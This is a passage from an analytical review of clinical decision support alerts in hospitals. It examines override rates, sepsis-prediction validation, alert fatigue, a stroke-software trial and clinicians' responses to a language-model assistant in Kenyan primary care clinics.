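| Prescribing for older patients | 2–87 | 14–57 |
| Kidney function | 74–97 | 27–88 |

Some of these ranges don't match the individual results in the same review. One study reported that only 12% of kidney overrides were appropriate, and none of the reviewed studies reported that more than 84% of interaction overrides were appropriate.

The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate varies so widely between studies that it is hard to explain by differences in doctors' behaviour. In two of the studies, both covering 2009 to 2011, clinicians overrode about 60% of interaction alerts. Reviewers considered 12% of these overrides appropriate in one study and 68% in the other. In two intensive-care studies from 2016 and 2017, the figures were 0% and 82%.

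The settings and alerts differed, and the criteria for judging an override appropriate probably did too. Suppose 100 doctors override an interaction alert and give the reason "will monitor", but only 40 of them order the blood test. Reviewers who accept the stated reason would count 100 appropriate overrides, while reviewers who look for the test would count 40. In the two studies from 2009 to 2011, reviewers within each study agreed closely (kappas of 0.89 and 0.84), which shows that each team applied its criteria consistently, but not that both teams used the same ones.

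The same problem affects judgments about whether the alerts themselves were appropriate. Reviewers in Riyadh found that 80% of a sample of alerts were appropriate, compared with 7% in Seoul. The Riyadh reviewers counted an alert as appropriate if it had fired according to its rule, while the Seoul reviewers also required it to suit the patient's condition. Under the Riyadh definition, a rule that works as intended can score well even if most of its alerts are useless.

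The choice of sample also affects estimates of how many overrides are appropriate. Two clinical pharmacists in Riyadh judged 307 overrides and found 79% appropriate. They reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicate-drug alerts were far more common than the others. Weighting each type by its number of overrides raises the figure to about 87%. A pilot study at the same hospitals used a random sample of 92 alerts and found only 59% appropriate. The researchers were still developing their criteria during the pilot, which may explain part of the gap.

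The reasons doctors enter for overrides are often too uninformative to help reviewers. In Riyadh, doctors selected no reason for 38% of overrides and gave only "physician approved override" for 43%. About two-thirds of the free-text entries were meaningless characters, such as "Gjgfh".

### Drug-allergy alerts

Légat and colleagues report that clinicians at two large academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, so the share they heeded fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%.

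Clinicians may have paid less attention over time, but the alerts may also have become less useful. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, studied opioid alerts at two Boston hospitals over the same decade. About 38% of the recorded reactions were non-immune side effects, such as an upset stomach. According to *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling*, 30–50% of allergy entries also lack enough information to judge the patient's risk.

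The most detailed recent figures come from a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analyses all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers there received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The alerts concerned 9,111 patients, an average of about 11 each. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs.

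In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52–70% of the alerts. The lower figure is easier to defend, because a dose given before the allergy was recorded might be the one that caused the reaction. Even a later dose does not prove tolerance, which the researchers inferred from administration records. Those records show that the patient received the drug but not what happened afterwards.

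Prescribers also seem to have taken little account of the patient's history. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of earlier use. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect a false alert and choose a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default one.

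The harm from these overrides is hard to estimate. Masud and colleagues cite a finding that inappropriate overrides increase the risk of an adverse drug event sixfold. Légat and colleagues found only one study of the consequences of overriding allergy alerts, in which adverse events were infrequent. Both findings could be true, because a small risk may still be small after a sixfold increase.

### How a good model produces mostly false alerts

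Predictive models also produce mostly false alerts when the condition is rare, as in the earlier embolism example. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will develop sepsis (organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection). It flags 16 of those 20 patients and 98 of the other 980, so 16 of its 114 alerts, or 14%, are correct.

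Raising the model's specificity from 90% to 95% would halve false alerts to 49 and raise its positive predictive value to 25%. Improving the sensitivity would not help much, because even catching all 20 cases would raise the positive predictive value only to 17%.

The positive predictive value also depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts. Suppose each of the 114 flagged patients triggers five alerts during their stay. If an alert is correct only when sepsis begins within the next eight hours, perhaps one of the five will qualify for each of the 16 patients with sepsis. Only 16 of the 570 alerts are then correct, so the positive predictive value falls from 14% to about 3% with the same model and patients.

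### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large US vendor of electronic health records, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested its first version on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, and it triggered alerts for 18% of the hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. It also caught few cases that clinicians had missed. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics.

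Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes and dated onset to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can learn to predict what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened.

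Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Three evaluations published in 2026 found that it ranks patients much better than the first version, but most of its alerts are still false. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at three Boston-area hospitals, without local training. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham. Clinicians did not see the scores in the last two studies.

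| | Version 1, Michigan | Version 2, four systems | Version 2, Boston area | Version 2, Mass General Brigham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 38,455 | 227,091 | 31,951 | 198,494 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold (%) | 33 | 60 | 62 | 82 |
| Positive predictive value (%) | 12 | 13–26 | 14.5 | 11 |

These columns are not directly comparable because their thresholds and definitions of sepsis differ. The four-system study is a fairer comparison because it ran both versions on the same patients. At 60% sensitivity, the positive predictive value was 7–14% for version 1 and 13–26% for version 2.

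That sensitivity excludes patients who developed sepsis before the model could score them reliably, which it cannot do in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%.

The high AUROCs are partly due to patients who were easy to classify. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. It also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, which is often ordered when sepsis is suspected. In the four-system study, the AUROC fell much less when limited to scores from before clinicians ordered cultures,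 antibiotics or lactate, so it is unclear how much warning the model adds.

The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same patients at Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance and 0.94 under the one used for hospital quality reporting. The definition with the highest AUROC did not have the highest positive predictive value, because it counted fewer patients as having sepsis.

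Tuttle and colleagues found that the measured performance of sepsis predictions depended heavily on the unit of analysis. When they counted each hospitalization once, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed predictions hour by hour, counting a prediction as correct if sepsis began within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The usual hospitalization-level method compares scores from different periods, because it takes the highest score before onset for patients with sepsis but the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else.

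The hourly results are closer to what a bedside clinician would experience, but they can understate how useful the alerts are, because an alert 10 hours before onset counts as false even though it might have helped. The study is also a preprint about one regional network, and a locally trained version would probably have done better. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.84.

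Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the Epic sepsis model, and more than 100 organizations still used the original. Earlier research found that version 1 performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital therefore cannot assume that another hospital's results will apply to it.

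### Too many alerts or too few relevant ones

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. One is that clinicians receive more alerts than they have time to consider. The other is that they learn to ignore alerts because so few are relevant. Removing any alerts, even correct ones, should help if the problem is volume, but a hospital should remove only the irrelevant ones if the problem is relevance.

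In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations with 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The researchers could not review that many for relevance, so as a substitute they used repeats, which were reminders the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

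The data gave some support to both explanations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% with three reminders per visit would accept 14% with four and about 10% with five. Acceptance was a further 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Busier clinicians, measured by number of visits, were no more or less likely to accept reminders. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is difficult to explain by volume alone.

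These associations may arise partly because ignoring reminders leads to more of them. If a clinician ignores a flu vaccine reminder, the software will probably show it again at the patient's next visit, so clinicians who ignore more reminders would receive more reminders and more repeats. To separate cause from effect, a hospital could suppress repeats for a random half of its clinicians and compare how often each half accepts the remaining reminders.

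Alert fatigue is usually defined as a decline in response over time, but Ancker and colleagues found no such decline for six newly introduced reminders. In another study they cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Reminders may hold doctors' attention longer if they help the patient being treated, but two studies of such different alerts are not enough to show this.

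Low relevance has slightly more support than high volume as an explanation for overrides. It fits the results from Seoul, where only 7% of alerts suited the patient and doctors overrode more than half of those, but the Seoul study had no comparison group with better alerts. The New York study provides little evidence about drug alerts because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further.

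### Whether more types of data reduce false alerts

An alert may be false because the software lacks information that the clinician has. The bleeding detector that Tariq and colleagues describe kept flagging patients after surgery because it analysed only the scan, not the surgical record.

Adding that record could prevent these false alerts, but it could also hide dangerous bleeding. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector flags 200 head scans. Fifty show new bleeding in patients who have not had surgery. The other 150 are from patients who have, and 10 of these show a new bleed that needs treatment, so only 60 of the 200 alerts are useful. If the software suppresses every alert after surgery, all 50 remaining alerts are useful, but the hospital gets no warning for 10 of the 60 patients who need treatment. A better design might compare each scan with the patient's previous one and alert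 the radiologist only if the amount of blood has grown.

Tariq and colleagues do not report how many false alerts the detector produced, and they do not test a version with access to surgical records. They consider it unclear whether multimodal models outperform simpler ones enough to justify the extra data and technical work.

The intensive-care studies described earlier found that multimodal models raised the AUROC by 4.4% on average, for example from 0.80 to 0.835. By a rough calculation, that example improvement might cut false alerts by almost a fifth, from about 356 to 290 per 1,000 patients, but it would raise the positive predictive value only from 4.3% to 5.2%. This calculation assumes that 2% of patients have the condition, that the threshold gives a sensitivity of 80%, and that the scores of patients with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width.

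An average gain therefore does not solve the problem, although the right context might reduce a specific type of false alert much more, as in the surgical example. The second Epic model had roughly double the positive predictive value of the first at the four health systems. Epic had changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and each system had trained the second model on local patients, so the improvement does not show what adding images or notes would achieve.

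All of these logs record alerts from written rules or predictive models. Logs of language-model alerts would be harder to analyse because a model may word the same warning differently each time, so researchers would have to decide which alerts are repeats before counting them. The next section describes how clinicians in Kenya responded to red alerts from a language-model system.

### Removing and retargeting alerts

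A hospital that wants fewer alerts should first find out which types account for most of them. In Riyadh, eliminating half of the duplicate-drug alerts would have reduced the total by 40%, while eliminating every drug-allergy alert would have reduced it by only 0.3%. Drug-allergy alerts were also among those that doctors most often overrode wrongly. Reviewers considered 14 of 37 such overrides inappropriate.

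After less than a year, the hospitals did switch off one alert, which suggested changing from an injection to tablets. Doctors had overridden 97.8% of these alerts, and reviewers considered all 18 overrides in their sample appropriate. But this alert accounted for only 0.5% of the total, so switching it off hardly changed the number of interruptions.

Légat and colleagues describe a hospital that reduced its drug-allergy alerts by removing those caused by inactive ingredients. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which override rates fell after a hospital discontinued irrelevant alerts. A lower override rate is weak evidence that doctors paid more attention. Suppose doctors override 90 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. Doctors now override 40 of 50, so the rate falls from 90% to 80% even if they treat every remaining alert as before. A better measure is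 how often they heed the relevant alerts that remain.

Another option is to mute the software for a set time after each alert, which reduces the number of alerts without changing the model. In the four-system study of the Epic model, a simulated eight-hour mute substantially reduced alert volume, but most of the remaining alerts were false. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same mute lowered the hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. For example, if a patient triggers a false alert at 8 a.m. and begins to deteriorate at noon, the software sends no new alerts until 4 p.m. The software could end the mute early if the patient's score rises sharply.

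Few studies measure the harm from removing alerts. Alsaidan and colleagues mention a Saudi study that found no significant difference in medication errors between periods with one type of alert switched on and off. That is reassuring, but a small increase in rare errors is easy to miss. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, notes that only single-site studies have shown that it is feasible to rank alerts by severity or suppress them with machine learning.

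In the Alabama data, about 53,000 alerts were for drugs that the patient had received since the allergy was recorded. Prescribers heeded about 1% of alerts for drugs the patient had received before, so suppressing the 53,000 would remove roughly 530 that prescribers now act on. The rest cannot prevent harm directly, because prescribers already override them.

A hospital could test such a change by continuing to record the suppressed alerts and checking what happened to the patients. The test would need many cases. Even if reviewers examined 530 suppressed alerts of the kind that prescribers would have heeded and found no allergic reactions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 180.

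## Trials and before-and-after studies in live care

Randomized trials in live care can show how patients would have fared without the software, which hospital logs cannot, because chance decides which clinicians have it. Before-and-after studies are weaker because other changes at the hospital between the two periods could also explain the result.

### GOLDEN BRIDGE II

GOLDEN BRIDGE II tested a multimodal system in Chinese patients with ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. According to NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025), the software finds and characterises damaged areas on MRI scans. It then classifies the likely cause of the stroke and recommends guideline-based treatment to prevent another one.

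Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, report on 21,603 patients admitted to 77 hospitals within seven days of their first symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 38 hospitals to use the system and 39 to provide usual care. If they had randomized patients instead, doctors could have applied what they learned from the software to patients in the comparison group.

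The main outcome was a new vascular event, meaning another stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease. The hazard ratio compares the rate of these events in the two groups, and a value below 1 means the rate was lower with the system. The disability figures in the last row come from NeurologyLive's report of a 2024 conference presentation.

| Outcome | With the system | Usual care | Adjusted result (95% confidence interval) |
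|---|---|---|---|
| New vascular event within 3 months | 320 of 11,054 (2.9%) | 416 of 10,549 (3.9%) | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 440 of 11,054 (4.0%) | 576 of 10,549 (5.5%) | Hazard ratio 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95) |
| Recommended care steps carried out | 77,049 of 84,276 (91.4%) | 70,794 of 78,834 (89.8%) | Odds ratio 1.21 (1.17 to 1.26) |
| Disability at 3 months | 11.8% | 9.6% | Odds ratio 1.24 (0.97 to 1.59) |

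At three months, the hospitals with the system had about one fewer vascular event per 95 patients. BMJ Group reports no significant differences in disability, deaths from any cause or bleeding at three, six or 12 months.

The trial's abstract reports the share of recommended care that patients received, but not how often doctors followed or overrode the system's suggestions. The result therefore supports giving hospitals the system but provides little evidence about how clinicians reviewed its suggestions.

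### A small change in care and a larger change in outcomes

The improvement in recorded care looks too small to explain the drop in vascular events. On average, patients qualified for about 7.6 of the 13 care steps the researchers tracked. The completion rate was 1.6 percentage points higher with the system, or about one extra step for every eight patients.

If each extra step had gone to a different patient and removed that patient's entire risk of a vascular event, the steps would have prevented about 5 events per 1,000 patients at the usual-care rate of 3.9%. The trial found about 10 fewer events per 1,000, so the extra steps could explain at most half of the difference, unless they went to patients at unusually high risk.

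The system may also have improved care in ways that the 13 steps did not measure, such as matching the drug to the cause of the stroke. Or the two sets of hospitals may have differed from the start, since randomizing 77 hospitals balances the groups less reliably than randomizing 21,603 patients would. BMJ Group adds that differences in outpatient care after discharge might have affected the results.

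The trial was also open-label, so doctors knew whether their hospital had the system. Doctors who know researchers are testing new software may take more care with every patient. Knowing their hospital's group can also influence whether doctors investigate a new symptom and record a second stroke. Deaths are harder to miss than mild strokes, so a clear fall in deaths would have eased this concern.

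NeuroNews, covering a conference in May 2025, had reported a fall in deaths within 12 months, with a hazard ratio of 0.77 (P < 0.001). Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the final paper. The conference analysis may not have fully accounted for similarities between patients at the same hospital, which make a trial's estimates less precise than they would be if patients were independent. For vascular events at three months, treating every patient as independent would give a confidence interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.86, much narrower than the published 0.58 to 0.93.

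One physician who rated the paper for McMaster University called the results "slightly anomalous" because disability did not improve. Another rater pointed out that the system mainly aims to prevent the next stroke rather than treat the current one. That explains much of the lack of improvement, since disability depends heavily on the damage from the first stroke. Even if every prevented event would have left a patient disabled, disability would have fallen by only about one percentage point. But the 2024 figures suggest an increase in disability, and their confidence interval includes a substantial one.

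Several raters doubted that the result would apply to hospitals with more resources or better adherence to guidelines. *Stroke Support System Linked to Fewer Vascular Events*, a news summary reposted by the stroke blogger oc1dean (2026), adds that the trial provided little evidence on severe strokes and that the system gave no advice on removing clots through a catheter. The researchers did not analyse length of stay or admission costs, so the trial does not support their statement, quoted by BMJ Group, that lower cost is a benefit of the tool. A technology company was among the funders.

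The results also cover only 77 hospitals, whereas *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2023) describes the random assignment of 80. The loss of three hospitals is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but if they left because of the system, the remaining hospitals would be a more favourable test of it.

### Faster treatment and structured imaging reports

Software can speed up care without measurably benefiting patients. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* compares treatment before and after hospitals introduced Brainomix 360 Stroke, which analyses brain scans. At primary stroke centres, the time from CT to the start of clot removal fell from 120 to 99 minutes. Patients' early recovery and later ability to function did not change significantly.

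Faster treatment should help stroke patients, so the 21 minutes saved may have produced a benefit too small for the study to detect. Hospitals may also have changed staffing or transfer arrangements during the same period, in which case the software would account for only part of the time saved.

Decision support software can also use the radiologist's interpretation if the report is in a form it can read. *Integrating Radiology & Clinical Decision Support to Drive Management* (Avanaki, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes a pathway for emergency patients with suspected viral pneumonia. A reporting tool standardized the interpretation of chest X-rays and CT scans, using categories that included negative, indeterminate, atypical and typical. A second system combined this result with the rest of the pathway to help doctors decide whether to admit the patient.

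Among 9,036 patients between July 2020 and December 2021, those whose images pointed more strongly to pneumonia had higher odds of admission (odds ratios of 1.71 to 1.97). This shows that the reports and the admission decisions agreed, but not that the pathway improved the decisions, because doctors have always admitted more patients with abnormal scans and the researchers had no comparison group without the pathway. Admission is also a poor standard for judging whether the report was right, because the report could influence the decision to admit.

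The comparison between X-rays and CT scans is more informative for anyone designing a multimodal system:

| First X-ray result | Patients who also had a CT | CT gave the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 642 | 389 (60.7%) |
| Typical of viral pneumonia | 101 | 24 (23.8%) |

A system that read only the X-ray report would often have used a different category from one that read the CT report. Avanaki and colleagues conclude that CT helped to exclude pneumonia suspected on an X-ray. However, 67 of the 101 patients with typical X-rays had an indeterminate or atypical CT, and at most 10 could have had a negative one. The table covers only patients whose doctors wanted a CT, and a negative X-ray is probably more reliable in patients who did not seem to need a CT.

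### How AI Consult decides when to interrupt

Penda Health uses AI Consult in primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training see most patients. AI Consult analyses typed notes and other entries in the health record, but not images. Studies of the tool are still useful here because they recorded how clinicians responded to individual suggestions.

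*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the tool. In the first, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. The second version runs in the background. Each time a clinician finishes typing and leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), the health record sends everything entered so far to the language model GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider.

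| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A check mark |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge to continue |

A red alert is a soft stop, because the clinician can acknowledge it and change nothing. Without the green mark, clinicians waited in case an alert was still on its way.

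Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Checking after each field avoided this problem but could cause repeated alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was still writing the notes, acknowledging it counted as leaving the notes field. The software then checked the unfinished notes and could raise another red alert, which the clinician had to acknowledge. Testers found this loop before the launch, and engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering a check.

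Penda set the thresholds between colours by describing each level of severity in the model's instructions and adding examples, not by choosing numerical cutoffs. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Many gaps in the patient's history did too at first, but Penda relaxed that standard because it would have required clinicians to document far more than they normally did. It is harder to predict which alerts will change after rewording an instruction than after raising a numerical threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, so each change requires a new test on stored cases.

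Some problems appeared only in the clinics. The tool slowed when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to rework it to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the alert came too late to help.

### The 2025 quality study

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their flow chart add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the documentation of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

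The study reports the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. Together, these imply the approximate error rates in the last two columns:

| Type of error | Relative reduction (%) | Visits per error avoided | Implied rate without the tool (%) | Implied rate with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32 | 11.3 | 28 | 19 |
| Tests | 10 | 27.8 | 36 | 32 |
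| Diagnosis | 16 | 18.1 | 35 | 29 |
| Treatment | 13 | 13.9 | 55 | 48 |

Even with the tool, clinicians made what the raters considered a treatment error in almost half of visits. But the raters judged the written record, which the tool prompts clinicians to complete. A clinician who gives advice without writing it down will appear to have made an error, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. This fits the table, where history-taking improved the most.

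Patients' own reports differed less between the groups. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 40% of patients answered these calls. Ratings by GPT-4.1 showed larger reductions than the physicians' ratings did (19% for diagnostic errors and 22% for treatment errors). GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the model that gave the advice and may rate notes that follow that advice more favorably, so the physicians' ratings are the better evidence.

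All the clinicians who answered an anonymous survey said AI Consult improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the effect "substantial". This shows that the tool was welcome, which matters for adoption, but it is weak evidence of better care because clinicians rarely learn whether a patient would have done worse without an alert. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors work for Penda.

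### The "left in red" rate

Penda tracked overrides with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. This rate depends on what the clinician changed after the alert, unlike a count of clicks. Penda also ran the tool in the background for clinicians without access, which showed how often their visits would have ended in red.

In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases in training sessions, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell substantially, and the effect on errors grew. The quality study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and this campaign, and a hospital that only installed the software might see a much smaller effect.

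The measure has two weaknesses. A clinician can turn a red alert green by editing the note without changing the treatment, and, like any override rate, the measure counts a correct override as a failure. If a hospital ranks clinicians by this rate, those who reject a wrong alert will look worse than those who accept it, which could encourage automation bias.

### The 2026 randomized trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult also improved patients' outcomes. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They added no incentives to follow its advice.

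The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned visit to a hospital or emergency service, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which clinicians had the tool.

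Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool but is not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and the interval makes an effect of that size unlikely. The tool could still have a smaller benefit or slightly increase failures.

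Raters in the quality study found treatment errors in about half of visits, while only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. The contrast is smaller than it seems, because most of what raters call an error evidently does not lead to a failure within two weeks. Either the illness clears up anyway or the harm takes longer to appear, as when untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later.

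In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel again gave higher ratings to notes by clinicians who had the tool, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the higher ratings may again overstate the change in care. The tool did not change how often patients with a fever received antibiotics. Average spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 that the language model cost, but that comparison leaves out the cost of installing and maintaining the system.

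Agweyu and colleagues attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. They caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. They cite one estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

### How crude and adjusted results can disagree

The crude failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, yet the adjusted odds ratio favours it. This can happen if the two groups treated different shares of their patients at clinics where failure is common. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

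| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Failures at both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool reduces failures at each clinic but appears to increase them overall, because three-quarters of the patients treated with it attend clinic A, where failures are more common. Comparing patients treated with and without the tool within each clinic removes this distortion.

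The real trial had the same kind of imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of patients in the AI group but 8.6% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%. Agweyu and colleagues had randomized clinical officers rather than patients, and the officers at each clinic did not divide evenly between the groups. Their main analysis therefore adjusted for both the clinic and the officer.

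The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model and on only 196 failures. The estimates favouring the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics are weaker evidence than they appear, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Estimates for clinics with few failures will tend to be close to that average whatever happened there. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, and a few failures among them could shift the estimate slightly.

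### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial also provides the most direct evidence in this field on clinicians' responses to a language model in live care. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged both the advice and the clinician's response. The paper's flow figure gives these counts:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
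| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The panel rated 918 of the 1,000 pieces of advice (91.8%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Of these 918, clinicians followed 180 fully and 532 in part, and rejected 206 (22%) outright.

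Of the 42 pieces of advice in the two unsafe categories, clinicians fully followed 9 (21%), about the same share as for safe advice (20%). They partly followed 16 and rejected 17 (40%). They rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, which suggests that review caught some of the unsafe advice. With only 42 cases, though, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 56%.

Clinicians rejected good advice in 206 cases and accepted bad advice, fully or partly, in 25. The difference was mainly because bad advice was rare. The 25 cases could still have done more harm in total if the bad advice was seriously unsafe and much of the rejected good advice concerned minor details.

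The panel considered only 284 of the 1,000 responses (28.4%) justified, and the share depended heavily on the type of response:

| Clinician's response | Judged justified | Judged not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 (92%) | 15 |
| Followed partly | 86 (15%) | 487 |
| Not followed | 18 (8%) | 214 |

The low overall figure comes mostly from partial responses, which account for 487 of the 716 responses that the panel considered unjustified. Suppose an alert tells Mrs. Lind's doctor to stop dabigatran and repeat the creatinine test, and the doctor only stops the drug. The log would record partial adherence whether the doctor forgot the test or knew that the laboratory was already running one. The panel may have been strict, since it rejected most partial responses even though it rated much of the advice as only "mostly" appropriate, or clinicians may have followed the easy part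 of the advice and left out the important part. The published counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Only 8% of outright overrides were justified, whereas reviewers in Seoul approved almost all the overrides they examined, probably because so few of the alerts there suited the patient. At Penda, ignoring a red alert was usually wrong, but clinicians still did it in nearly a quarter of cases, so better alerts evidently do not guarantee that clinicians will follow them.

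The panel worked from the written record and did not examine the patients, so it may have missed good reasons that clinicians did not write down, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test. The sample contained only red alerts, so it cannot show how often AI Consult gave a green mark to a dangerous plan, or whether clinicians noticed when it did.

### Whether clinicians keep the skill to override

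A clinician can reject a wrong suggestion only if they can judge the case without the software. If regular use weakens that ability, a system could pass its first trial and then become less safe, even if the software never changed.

Suppose software misses 10% of lung clots and a radiologist working alone also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 10 of every 1,000 clots. If years of reliance on the software raise the radiologist's own miss rate to 20%, together they miss 20. When the software is out of service, the radiologist then misses 200 of every 1,000 clots instead of 100.

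The quality study at Penda offers some evidence of the opposite effect. The share of visits in which clinicians with AI Consult received an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, and Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians learned to avoid errors before the tool flagged them. But Penda was still adjusting the tool's instructions and thresholds during the first month, which could have reduced red alerts by itself. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that trigger fewer red alerts. The software was running throughout, so the fall does not show how clinicians would perform without it.

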